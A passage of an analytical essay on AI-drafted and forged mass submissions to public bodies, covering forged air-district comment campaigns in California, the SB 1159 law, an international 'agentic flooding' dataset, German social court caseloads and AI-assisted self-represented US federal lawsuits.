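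It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the result. The proposal failed 7–5 and would also have failed on a 6–6 tie, so the campaign decided the outcome only if it moved at least two members. Agency insiders thought it almost certainly had an influence. Klink claimed more, but he was promoting his work in a sponsored article. Environmental groups that lost the vote also have a reason to blame the emails.

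Board members had other reasons to vote no. In the weeks before the meeting, the local US Attorney, Bill Essayli, threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Supervisor V. Manuel Perez (2025), one of the seven, said he had opposed the rules because of the cost to homeowners and small businesses. Many of the comments raised the same concern, but he could easily have come to it without them.

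### The Bay Area emails

A smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area produced better evidence of forgery. The Common Sense Coalition, backed by a regional business group, emailed board members of the Bay Area Air District through Speak4, a platform that also advertises AI features. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed that at least 10 of them (about 12%) were sent without the named person's consent.

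These details come from *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), a press release from the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation that wants stricter air rules. Takemura also reports that ten people denied sending the emails. As in Southern California, it is unclear whether AI wrote any of these messages.

The 85 emails were requests for studies of how air rules affect the local economy, and board members could have read them all in an afternoon. According to the Sierra Club, the law already requires the district to do such studies, so the district could answer the argument in a sentence. But it took a records request and a newspaper investigation to find out that some of the senders were not real supporters. The emails went privately to board members, so residents had no public list to check for their own names.

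Replying to an email can sometimes quickly expose it as a forgery. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails that CiviClick had sent in support of a gas pipeline, and the supposed writers told them they had sent nothing. This works if the reply reaches the person named and that person answers, but in the South Coast check 97% did not answer.

### Who had to show that the comments were real

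South Coast did not ask senders to prove who they were, so in effect it presumed that each email came from the person named until someone showed otherwise. This is sensible when an item attracts five comments, because almost nobody has a reason to forge them and staff can phone anyone who seems suspicious. It is much riskier when a paid campaign delivers thousands of them.

The agency then had to do the checking, and an answer could affect the vote only if it came before 6 June. If staff had spent five minutes contacting each sender and recording any reply, they would have needed almost 1,700 hours to cover all 20,000 emails. At the response rate they actually got, they would have heard from about 580 people and learned nothing about the rest. An automatic confirmation message would have taken far less staff time, but it would not have made people reply.

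After the vote, some of the work of checking the emails fell to the people named as their senders. The website *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* lets residents search the opposing comments and report any they did not send. They can recognise a forgery at once, but only if they know about the website and think to search it.

CiviClick was in a better position to settle the matter. A company that sends messages for other people can easily prove they consented if it records when and how each person agreed, just as a taxpayer can produce her income records. An agency could ask bulk senders to submit consent records with their comments, and could check a random sample. This would place a burden of production on the company without asking anything more of a resident who writes alone. A company could also forge its records, but that would be riskier than submitting none.

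Prosecutors can demand such records. In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local politicians made a similar request the following month, covering both campaigns. (Astroturfing means disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement.) No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote about the case in March.

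### Forged names and machine drafting

Suppose the retiree who could not afford to adapt his home had asked a chatbot to write his email. He would have got help with his grammar without deceiving anyone, and the agency would still have learned that a particular homeowner expected the rules to cost more than he could pay. Now suppose a consultant had typed the same email by hand and signed it with a stranger's name. The agency would think it had heard from a homeowner who never wrote, and the stranger would appear to hold an opinion they may not share.

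An AI-text detector would flag the retiree's honest email and pass the consultant's forgery. Machine authorship is especially poor evidence of forgery in public comments, because many people who find official procedures difficult have good reason to ask for help.

A false name does the most damage where readers have to take the writer's word, as with the testimony argument on LessWrong. A comment such as "I live here and I oppose this" has value only if a real resident meant it. A resident who reads a machine-generated draft and chooses to send it does mean it.

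Machine drafting can mislead even when every signatory has consented. Staff can recognise 20,000 copies of a form letter, read one and record how many people signed it. If software rewrites the letter for each signatory, staff may have to read every version to check for new points, and board members may mistake one organised campaign for thousands of people writing independently. CiviClick sells this kind of personalisation, though it says it did not use AI for the heater campaign.

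### California's new law

State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 on 18 February 2026, the day after the *Los Angeles Times* story. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* quotes him as saying that public engagement relies on "some friction, some effort". If AI reduces the effort to nothing, he argued, a politician can no longer tell what matters to people. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against the bill at any stage. The governor signed it on 30 September.

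Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes one of the new protections as making clear that comments at local government meetings must come from real people. The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), does three main things:

- It states that AI systems and robots are not "persons" or "members of the public" under seven state laws on public records, meetings, rulemaking and the environment.
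- It lets people use AI for their own dealings with an agency, if the amount is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".
- It forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted an agency.

The first provision may change little. The Assembly committee noted that no agency had been treating AI systems as people, so the bill's effect was unclear. The second protects people like the retiree who uses a chatbot to write a comment. Lawmakers added it after privacy and free-speech groups objected to the original bill.

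The third comes closest to covering the wrong in the South Coast and Bay Area cases, but it applies only if AI was used. If Clevinger's denial is true, someone could send the same emails again without breaking this part of the law, even if thousands of the names were false. Prosecutors would have to rely on older laws against impersonation and fraud. A ban on knowingly submitting a comment in someone's name without permission would have covered the forgery whatever software produced it. The new section also sets no penalty of its own.

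The law also does not specify who must prove that a comment came from a machine. It allows agencies to use the detection tools that a separate California law requires large AI companies to provide, but the committee's analysis describes those tools as covering audio, images and video, so they would not help with a text email. Oakland Privacy, one of the two groups that opposed the bill, warned that officials would have to decide whether a comment came from a machine without clear criteria, and might need to intrude on people's privacy to decide accurately. It pointed out that people can comment at local meetings under an alias. The other opponent, the First Amendment Coalition, feared that an agency could call someone an AI and ignore them.

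South Coast is considering its own changes, including a secure website for comments and a check that each sender is human. This check would stop a fully automated program, but not a paid worker entering names from a list. Planning consultants interviewed by Planning Magazine suggested asking for a ZIP code, which is easy for residents to give and reveals little about them. However, anyone who buys a marketing list of names and addresses already has the ZIP codes. Confirming each comment with the person named would be harder to evade, but it would require more effort from the carers, shift workers and disabled people who found it easier to take part online.

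## Requests and objections sent to public bodies in eleven countries

The emails about gas heaters came from one campaign against one proposal. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched twelve countries for public bodies under similar pressure. They collected 84 cases from eleven of those countries, including disability claims in Brazil and objections to property valuations in the Netherlands.

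The term "agentic flooding" refers to a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. The flooding is quantitative if more requests arrive and qualitative if each request becomes longer or more complex. The definition counts ordinary chatbots as agents, and in almost every case a person used a chatbot to write the text and then submitted it manually.

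### How the researchers chose the cases

Schmitz and colleagues divided government into 13 areas, such as benefits, tax and the courts. For each area in each country, they asked a language model with web search to suggest services that might be affected. It suggested 2,288. A human reviewer removed 78, and language models researched the rest. A service had to meet three criteria to enter the dataset:

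- There was a specific and plausible way for AI to make the service easier to use, such as drafting a complaint that someone could submit online.
- Official statements or another good source showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation.
- A government body or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

Fewer than 4% of the suggested services passed, and the third criterion was the hardest to meet.

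| Feature | Cases | Share of the 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials attribute the surge to AI | 58 | 69% |
| Only outside sources attribute it to AI | 26 | 31% |
| Cheap text is the mechanism | about 73 | 87% |
| More requests (quantitative) | 50 | 60% |
| Longer or more complex requests (qualitative) | 76 | 90% |
| Both | 42 | 50% |

In 34 cases, requests became longer or more complex without a reported rise in their number. A limit on how many requests each person may send would do little to help those services.

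The first author reviewed all 2,210 cases and agreed with the model's recommendation in all but 28. The recommendations may have been accurate, or the reviewer may have deferred to them. No second person coded the cases independently.

### Limits of the dataset

The definition requires AI to have caused the surge, but the criteria only require a credible source to have said it did. Schmitz and colleagues accept that their data cannot show how much AI contributed or how common flooding is. Only 25 cases have figures covering several years, and in some of those demand was rising before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have started those surges, though it may have prolonged them.

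Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. This is persuasive where staff can point to signs such as invented judgments. But officials read the same news, so their mistakes may not be independent, and an overworked department may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own decisions. The search also kept only services where someone had blamed AI, so the agreement among the 84 partly results from how the researchers chose them.

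The same method probably misses other cases, because an official may recognise a chatbot's style in a ten-page complaint but not in a form with a few short boxes. This could also explain why text that takes little effort to produce accounts for so much of the dataset. Researchers can test the link to AI more directly where they can read the submissions, as with self-represented lawsuits in US federal courts.

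### German social courts

Germany's social courts decide disputes over benefits, pensions, health insurance and disability. Schmitz and colleagues write that some of these courts largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and that some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

The 55% increase covers only urgent applications in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, according to NRV (2026), a German judges' association. A party files one to ask a court for a temporary order while the main dispute continues. Ordinary suits are far more common, and in the same state they rose by 9.3%, from 60,671 to 66,308, according to the justice ministry, JM NRW (2026). They had fallen every year since 2018 and, even after the rise, were still 26% below that year's level.

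Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of one of the state's eight social courts, shows the same difference.

| New cases in Duisburg | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary suits | 8,865 | 9,770 | +10.2% |
| Urgent applications | 705 | 1,080 | +53.2% |
| Total | 9,570 | 10,850 | +13.4% |

Other courts report similar increases in total cases. Cases rose by about 16% in Berlin, according to Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg (2026), and by 8.2% in Saxony, according to Medienservice Sachsen. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) cites a survey by a judges' journal that found ordinary suits rose by 10% in 2025 and urgent cases by 47%.

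The Duisburg court largely attributes the jump in urgent applications to AI. Many came from people without a lawyer, who increasingly use free chatbots because they struggle with German or can't find a specialist. The texts are often extremely long, and judges regularly find arguments based on invented laws or judgments. This is good evidence that people are using chatbots, but it doesn't show how many would have applied without them. Nobody has to label a machine-written text, so Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) bases its estimates of AI use on judges' experience.

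Other causes are possible. The Duisburg report mentions that a regional authority changed its policy on paying for daycare assistants, which led mostly to urgent cases. In Hesse, where cases rose by almost 20%, Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026) cites economic strain and living costs.

Disputes with jobcentres, which pay benefits to people out of work or on low incomes, grew even faster in 2026. Sell (2026) reports in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* that urgent cases rose by 125% and ordinary suits by about 19% from January to July. The study he discusses suggests financial pressure as one cause, while a welfare group says that jobcentres have become harsher. Hardship could explain why people need a quick decision, and chatbots could be helping more of them ask for one.

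Many of these claimants have a good case. About a third of the jobcentre suits that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction. Most of those suits probably began before the surge, so the figure is weak evidence of how often chatbot-drafted claims succeed. But if having to write to a court used to deter people, some of those who didn't sue would have won.

### Why a legal duty makes a service vulnerable

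A court can't stop listening, unlike the would-be investor in Wigmore's example. NRV notes that judges must carefully examine what the parties submit, even when a chatbot wrote it.

German social courts must also investigate the facts themselves. According to DSGT (2025), a German association for social law, judges often have to extract the facts from official files of several thousand pages. A claimant has a lighter burden of production than an American plaintiff because the court has to look for evidence too.

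The claimant can still lose if the court is not convinced. The judge must be almost certain that the claim is valid in an ordinary suit, but only has to find it more likely than not in an urgent case, where the applicant must also show why it cannot wait. Urgent cases in Duisburg took 1.65 months on average in 2025, compared with 13.65 months for ordinary suits. An applicant doesn't need a lawyer and seldom has to pay court costs, so the effort of writing was one of the few things that limited the number of applications.

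To illustrate how the number and length of applications combine, suppose that Duisburg's urgent applications used to be 5 pages long and are now 20, and that a judge reads a page in two minutes. These page counts are invented.

| Reading time per year | 5 pages each | 20 pages each |
|---|---|---|
| 705 applications | 118 hours | 470 hours |
| 1,080 applications | 180 hours | 720 hours |

The rise in numbers alone would add 62 hours, and the extra length alone 352. Together they add about 600 hours, or roughly 20 a year for each of the court's 29 full-time-equivalent judges. That is manageable, but it doesn't include looking up citations, investigating facts or writing decisions. Since urgent applications take priority, other claimants may wait longer.

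Even a court's duty to respond has limits. *Mein Justizpostfach* (beck-aktuell, 2026) reports that a Berlin administrative court set such a limit in November 2026, after one man had sent more than 180,000 pages through the justice system's online mailbox. According to the headline, he sent 800 pages a day. A person can flood an unlimited digital channel like this with or without a chatbot.

### Freedom-of-information requests in Australia

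The duty can be even heavier with freedom-of-information requests, which ask an agency to release documents it holds. The person asking usually doesn't have to prove anything or give a reason. The agency has to search for the documents, decide what it can release and justify anything it withholds.

Schmitz and colleagues class the requests sent to Australia's federal government as quantitative flooding. The government considered reintroducing fees, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. A fee would discourage people from sending many requests, whether or not AI wrote them, but it would also apply to someone who wrote a single request unaided.

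The link to easier drafting is less obvious here than in the German courts, because a request may be only a sentence long and writing one was never much of an obstacle. A chatbot could still help someone work out which agency to ask and what to ask for, or produce hundreds of variations of a request. A rise in the number of requests doesn't show which of these uses is involved.

British agencies already have some protection. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* lists a cost limit and rules against vexatious and repeated requests. Lawmakers did not write these rules with machine-generated requests in mind. Under the regulator's guidance on vexatious requests, agencies consider a request's burden, motive and value, so they can refuse it without proving that a machine wrote it.

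### Consultations in Japan and Germany

Officials invited public comments on the Strategic Energy Plan in Japan and on environmental impact assessments in Germany. Schmitz and colleagues found that consultations in both countries received more comments, and longer or more complex ones. Authorities in both countries dismissed responses in batches, and the Japanese authorities also blocked some submissions by IP address.

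Dismissing submissions in batches is easier to defend in a consultation than in a benefits court, where a judge has to decide whether each claimant is entitled to money. But as with American comment dockets, someone still has to search the batch for a point the other comments missed.

Blocking an IP address saves even that work, because the comment never arrives. But it can shut out other people in the same office or library, and a determined sender can use another connection.

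Schmitz and colleagues write that the batch dismissals in both countries and Australia's fee appear effective. Their evidence is thin, because they did not measure how well any of the responses worked, and elsewhere they describe the fee only as something the government considered. Dismissing comments in bulk will reduce a backlog, but officials also need to know whether they threw out anything useful.

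### How governments responded

In about 47 of the 84 cases (56%), governments explicitly responded to the surge. Schmitz and colleagues sorted many of these responses into three groups.

| Response | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Added friction | 14 (17%) | Blocking IP addresses in Japan |
| Redesigned the service | 13 (15%) | A service for verifying case numbers in South Korea |
| Used AI tools | 21 (25%) | Analysing sentiment in comments on British local plans; detecting fake medical certificates in Brazil |

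The group counts add up to 48, so at least one service belongs in more than one group. Some governments only published guidance on using AI. The redesigns were all small changes, and most of the AI tools handled a single step. A Dutch reform stopped intermediary companies from collecting fees on some objections to property valuations, which made filing for other people less profitable.

Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far to be moderate. They found overworked staff, calls for more money and calls to relax legal duties to respond, but they think services are unlikely to collapse. They expect the risk to be greatest where a successful claim is worth money and the difficulty of applying used to keep people away, as in courts and tax offices.

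Duisburg's figures for 2025 mostly support this judgment. The number of unresolved cases rose by only 4.4%, and the average length of an ordinary suit fell from 14.8 months to 13.65. The court also received more new cases in every year from 2016 to 2021 than in 2025. But judges completed 8% fewer cases than in 2024, and the average length covers only finished suits, so it doesn't yet include delays to those still waiting. New cases rose by 13% for the court as a whole but by 21% per judge, because the court lost the equivalent of about two full-time judges.

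In August 2026 Christine Fuchsloch, president of Germany's Federal Social Court, warned that AI-assisted urgent cases could block the justice system (interview by Rath, 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*). In September, n-tv reported that urgent cases at one northern German court had more than doubled in a year (*KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht*, 2026).

The newspaper taz reports that in November the justice ministers of the German states called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a fee. According to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026), Saxony's minister was already considering a fee, and the state's courts have received complaints of up to 300 pages.

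Bumann records in *Die spezifischen Rahmenbedingungen des Sozialrechts und ihre Auswirkungen für Intensivkläger* that in August 2020, before ChatGPT was released, the state of Hesse proposed charging people who brought very large numbers of cases €30 at each level of court. The NRV has suggested a simple online service to help people file urgent applications and ordinary suits.

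## Self-represented lawsuits in US federal courts

A US federal court charges $405 to open a civil case, whereas German social courts seldom charge claimants anything. The complaint, the document that starts the case, has to explain why the dispute belongs in federal court and allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. Americans have had a right to represent themselves since 1789, but for decades self-represented litigants appeared in only about one in nine federal civil cases.

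A federal court can't turn cases away just because it is busy, although judges sometimes issue orders against individual litigants. Only Congress can create more judgeships. Judges must read a self-represented person's filings generously and overlook technical mistakes. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) describes Maritza Braswell, a magistrate judge in Colorado, who reads each of these filings carefully and has recently noticed many more of them.

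### The rise in cases

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since the 2005 fiscal year, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. Self-represented cases made up about 11% of the total until 2023 and 16.8% in 2025. (Federal fiscal years end on 30 September.)

That share also depends on how many people sue with a lawyer. The last column of this table shows the number of cases with a lawyer, calculated by dividing the number of self-represented cases by their share to get the total, then subtracting the self-represented cases.

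| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases | Cases with lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 average | 23,210 | about 11% | about 193,000 |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | about 213,000 |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | about 186,000 |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | about 205,000 |

Much of the 2024 jump in the self-represented share came from a fall in cases with lawyers. If those cases had stayed at their 2023 level, the share would have been about 13%. The number of self-represented cases is a better measure than the share. It was 18% above its long-run average in 2023, 36% above in 2024 and 79% above in 2025.

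Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to go to court. Cases with only a self-represented plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year before ChatGPT to 39,167 in 2025, while those with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The rise was also widespread. In all but six states, the 2025 figure was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

Vermont had the most extreme increase, from about 45 self-represented cases a year to more than 1,100 in 2024. In nearly all the new cases, the plaintiffs asked the court to order the immigration service to decide a delayed application. Online groups had shared instructions for suing in Vermont, which has a small, fast court. One Reddit user explained how to write the papers with Microsoft's chatbot and pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check them. Leaving Vermont out lowers the national share for that year by only half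 a percentage point.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise across about 2.8 million cases. Before ChatGPT came out, the share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff was growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Afterwards it grew by about 3 points a year, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. The share showed no clear jump when ChatGPT was released, which is consistent with people gradually learning to use it.

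### More activity in each case

A docket lists everything that happens in a case, such as motions, replies, orders and hearing dates. Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries to their cases. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT.

Recent cases are hard to compare with old ones because many have not finished. Suppose half of all cases take 6 months and half take 18, for an average of 12. Among cases filed in early 2025, only the 6-month ones would have ended by December, so averaging the finished cases would make courts look twice as fast as they were. Shah and Levy therefore compare only the first 180 days of each case, and drop any case filed less than 180 days before their data end on 31 December 2025. This gives old and new cases the same time to develop, but it provides little information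 about what happens later.

The 158% combines two changes. The average self-represented case went from 16.9 early entries to 23.3, a rise of 38%. Since total entries grew to 2.58 times their old level, the number of cases per court must have grown to about 1.87 times its old level, a rise of 87%. If a court used to receive 100 entries, the increase breaks down like this:

| Source of the increase | Extra entries |
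|---|---|
| More cases, each as active as before | 87 |
| More entries in the old number of cases | 38 |
| More entries in the additional cases | 33 |
| Total | 158 |

The 158% increase applies only to the latest quarter Shah and Levy could measure. The average increase over the whole period since ChatGPT's release was 64%.

Cases with lawyers also became busier, rising from 18.2 early docket entries per case to 22.5. The increase is smaller than in self-represented cases, but there are about five times as many cases with lawyers. Four extra entries in each of 200,000 cases add at least 800,000 entries a year, while the growth in self-represented cases adds about 570,000. These figures suggest that cases with lawyers account for more than half of the extra early activity, though the estimate is rough because the docket data cover only 54 of the 94 federal trial courts.

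### How many complaints contain machine-written text

To look for AI use directly, Shah and Levy ran the detector Pangram on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023. The share flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Because the 2026 figure is based on 36 of 200 complaints, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 24%.

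Shah and Levy sampled 1,600 complaints by both lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs, from a public archive that contains too few of the latter. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, the most detailed critique of their paper, mistakenly says that all 1,600 came from self-represented people. This makes Shah and Levy's evidence look stronger than it is, because the sample can't show whether the additional self-represented plaintiffs were the ones using AI.

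Cohen-Sasson studied only self-represented plaintiffs, using 12,842 complaints from civil rights cases and a category called "other statutory". He scored each complaint on how little its sentences vary in length, how many words typical of chatbots it uses and how varied its vocabulary is. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, so he took the share of later complaints that scored above a threshold and subtracted the share of earlier complaints that did. Among complaints not written on a standard court form, the increase was 13.9 percentage points.

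A Stanford study found much higher rates in California's state courts in 2026. State and local courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the Santa Clara County complaints examined in 2026. According to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), the share of self-represented people's complaints there with these signs rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. About a third of lawyers' complaints showed the same signs. Because the overall share is close to the lawyers' share, lawyers probably filed most of the AI-assisted complaints.

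The researchers found that one detector could flag from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. They therefore calibrated their method with nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had identified fake citations, and estimated how many new complaints resembled those filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT. This is a sensible way to get known examples of machine text, but the examples come from people who didn't check their citations, and careful users' filings may show fewer signs of it.

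Cohen-Sasson's 13.9 points and Stanford's 72% do not necessarily conflict. His figure is an average over nearly three years, in different courts, and he designed his measure to catch only obvious machine drafting.

### Whether AI-assisted complaints do worse

In the earlier model of drafting and checking, faster drafting brought in weaker claims, and the success rate fell from about 76% to 50%. Shah and Levy expected a similar effect but found hardly any. Their figures cover self-represented cases that ended within 180 days.

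| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

In the model, writers are assumed to know their own chances. If the new cases are about as good as the old ones, the difficulty of writing a complaint must have kept out people with both good and bad claims.

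In the same figures, the loss rate for self-represented people fell by 6 percentage points and their settlement rate rose by 3, which Georgetown Law reads as a sign of improvement. But the dismissal rate also rose by 3 points, and a plaintiff whose case is dismissed usually gets nothing. Losses and dismissals together fell from 79% to 76%, so the improvement is at most 3 points. The number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and the number of dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500.

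Even the extra settlements are ambiguous, because some may be nuisance payments like the one in Rosenberg and Shavell's example. Shah and Levy's data don't show how much anyone paid.

Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that his measure flagged with unflagged complaints from the same period. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Of the flagged complaints, 47.8% ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0% of the others.

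These figures cover only finished cases, without the correction Shah and Levy use. Flagged complaints became more common over time, so the flagged group is newer on average, and more of its slow cases are still open. Cases that a judge throws out quickly are therefore overrepresented among its finished cases. This could explain part or perhaps all of the 7.5-point gap.

The evidence that AI did not raise win rates is even weaker. Plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged cases that ended in a clear judgment (6.4%) and 28 of the 333 others (8.4%). With only three wins among the flagged cases, the study could have missed a sizeable improvement or decline.

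Cohen-Sasson offers some plausible reasons why flagged complaints might fare worse, if they do. Flagged complaints contain more legal citations, with a median of 6.0 per thousand words compared with 4.4 in unflagged ones. But a judge deciding whether a claim is plausible mainly needs facts about what happened to the plaintiff, and a chatbot can supply citations much more easily than facts. A chatbot may also encourage people to sue by agreeing that they have a good case. Or people with weak cases may be more likely to use one, perhaps because no lawyer would represent them.

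People who had not appeared earlier in Cohen-Sasson's sample filed 79.4% of the flagged complaints and 70.2% of the unflagged ones. This counts against the idea that a few habitual litigants are using chatbots to file one case after another. However, someone who had already sued in a state court, or over a different kind of dispute, would still count as a first-time filer.

### Whether AI caused the rise

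The MLex headline *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* attributes the increase in self-represented filings to AI, but neither paper claims to have proved that AI caused it. Chatbots became available to everyone at about the same time, so researchers have no similar group without access for comparison. Shah and Levy can only compare the years before and after ChatGPT. They say explicitly that they have not identified a causal effect, although their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven".

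The study's best evidence is that the growth was concentrated in simple kinds of lawsuit. It divides 86 categories of lawsuit into simple ones, where people often represented themselves before ChatGPT's release, and complex ones, where they rarely did. Civil rights and foreclosure cases count as simple, and patent cases count as complex. Early docket entries per self-represented case rose from 16.4 to 24.3 in the simple group but only from 19.0 to 19.2 in the complex group.

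The number of cases fits the argument less well, because people did not bring extra cases only where a template is enough. Dividing total entries per court by entries per case gives a rise of about 88% in simple cases and 80% in complex ones, although the complex group started from a much smaller base and includes immigration cases like those in Vermont.

Georgetown Law argues that economic hardship explains the rise at least as well. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, more people fell behind on their loans, and people who can't pay their credit card bills can't pay a lawyer either. Georgetown Law also argues that the simple categories of lawsuit affect poorer people, while patent owners and shareholders can afford lawyers.

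The number of defendants without a lawyer fell. It should have risen if unpaid debts were driving the increase, because lenders sue borrowers. Cohen-Sasson's figures on fee waivers, which let poor plaintiffs sue without paying the $405 fee in advance, also count against hardship as the main cause. The proportion of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver dropped from 42.3% to 35.9%. Given the average number of cases per quarter, these percentages imply about 550 more plaintiffs with a waiver each quarter and 1,720 more without one.

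Plaintiffs without a fee waiver account for about three quarters of the growth. Many could still have been short of money, since someone who can pay $405 may not have the thousands of dollars a lawyer would charge. The fees under discussion in Germany and Australia may do little to deter people who have a lot at stake, since a $405 fee did not prevent the surge.

Georgetown Law also finds a precedent in Shah and Levy's data, which it reads as showing that self-represented cases rose from 10% to 14% of the total between 2008 and 2012, during and after the financial crisis. Shah and Levy describe the share as stable over that period. Even if Georgetown Law is right, a severe recession raised the share by about 1 point a year, compared with 3 points a year after ChatGPT's release.

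A stronger alternative explanation is that the federal government stopped bringing cases on people's behalf. By October 2025, the consumer protection bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department's civil rights division froze new lawsuits and lost 70% of its lawyers. People who might once have relied on these agencies may have sued for themselves. Georgetown Law notes that the largest annual increase came in 2025.

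The number of self-represented cases was already about 8,300 above the long-run average when the 2024 fiscal year ended, nearly four months before the new administration took office in January 2025. The number rose by another 10,000 in 2025. Reduced enforcement therefore can't explain the first 45% of the increase, but it may have contributed to the rest.

The critique also says that the growth began in 2021, well before ChatGPT. A second court database that Shah and Levy use, which gives higher percentages than the first, partly supports this. The share fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021, during the pandemic, and the growth before ChatGPT only brought it back to 14.1% in 2022. By 2025 it had climbed to 19.9%, a level that neither study had recorded before.

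Georgetown Law's last objection is that AI-text detectors are unreliable and that nobody had tested Pangram on legal documents. But Shah and Levy tested it on 800 complaints from before ChatGPT and got one false alarm, a rate too low to account for 36 flags out of 200 in 2026. The test is weaker evidence that Pangram rarely misflags self-represented people, who wrote few of those complaints and may be more likely to write in a second language. It also doesn't show how much machine text Pangram misses, so the true figure could be well above 18%. The rise in lawsuits was measured from court records and doesn't depend on a detector.

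AI is the most likely explanation for much of the growth up to September 2024, since hardship and reduced enforcement each fit poorly with either the timing or the type of litigant. The evidence for 2025 is less clear, because the government reduced enforcement as chatbot use grew. Both may have contributed to the same lawsuit, if someone who found no agency willing to help then asked a chatbot to write the complaint.

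### Work for judges and opponents

Georgetown Law objects to calling self-represented people a burden on the courts, because they often have no other way to get into court. The objection is reasonable as a point about blame, but a judge has to deal with a motion regardless of who is at fault.

In an average court, the self-represented cases filed each quarter now produce about 2,650 docket entries in their first 180 days, up from about 1,030. The extra 1,620 entries would take the court 135 hours per quarter at five minutes each, or 810 hours at half an hour each. Nobody has measured the actual time per entry. An entry may be a routine scheduling note or a forty-page motion, and the count would not rise if motions became longer.

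So far the extra work has not visibly slowed the courts. The proportion of self-represented cases that end within 180 days is within its pre-pandemic range, and cases with lawyers show no clear delay either. At the social court in Duisburg, by contrast, judges completed fewer cases in 2025 while more arrived. US federal judges and their staff may be working longer hours, or many of the additional entries may need little attention.

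AI can also save a judge time. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that AI can make an otherwise incoherent filing legible, but can also add fabricated or overstated legal authority. The paper found no research on whether self-represented people can judge the quality of what a chatbot writes for them. At the median rates in Cohen-Sasson's sample, a 5,000-word complaint contains about 30 citations if his measure flags it and 22 if it doesn't. A reader can quickly check whether each case exists, but it takes longer to spot an unreliable argument that contains no invented cases. Dan Ho, a co-author of the Stanford study, told Focal News he worries that AI might produce such arguments.

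Opponents usually also have to respond to avoid losing by default. Many AI-flagged cases end early, but they can still be expensive for the defendant. A case can end before the defendant files an answer because the defendant's lawyer wrote a successful motion to dismiss, or because the judge threw out the complaint before the defendant had to do anything. Cohen-Sasson's categories don't distinguish between the two.

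Shah and Levy are particularly concerned about federal agencies, which can't easily hire more lawyers when more people sue them. The Vermont cases illustrate the problem, but the agency's workload isn't enough to judge whether the extra lawsuits are worthwhile. Some applicants in those cases had waited two years or more for a routine decision, and a lawsuit may have been the only way to get one.

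The Stanford study can't show how the work is changing in state courts, because it measures how complaints were drafted, not how many people sued or what happened next. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the study also leaves out debt collection. Georgetown Law says that companies use AI to file debt collection claims in bulk, hoping to win by default. The people who have to answer these machine-written complaints often have no lawyer.

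## Court rulings on who must check AI-drafted filings

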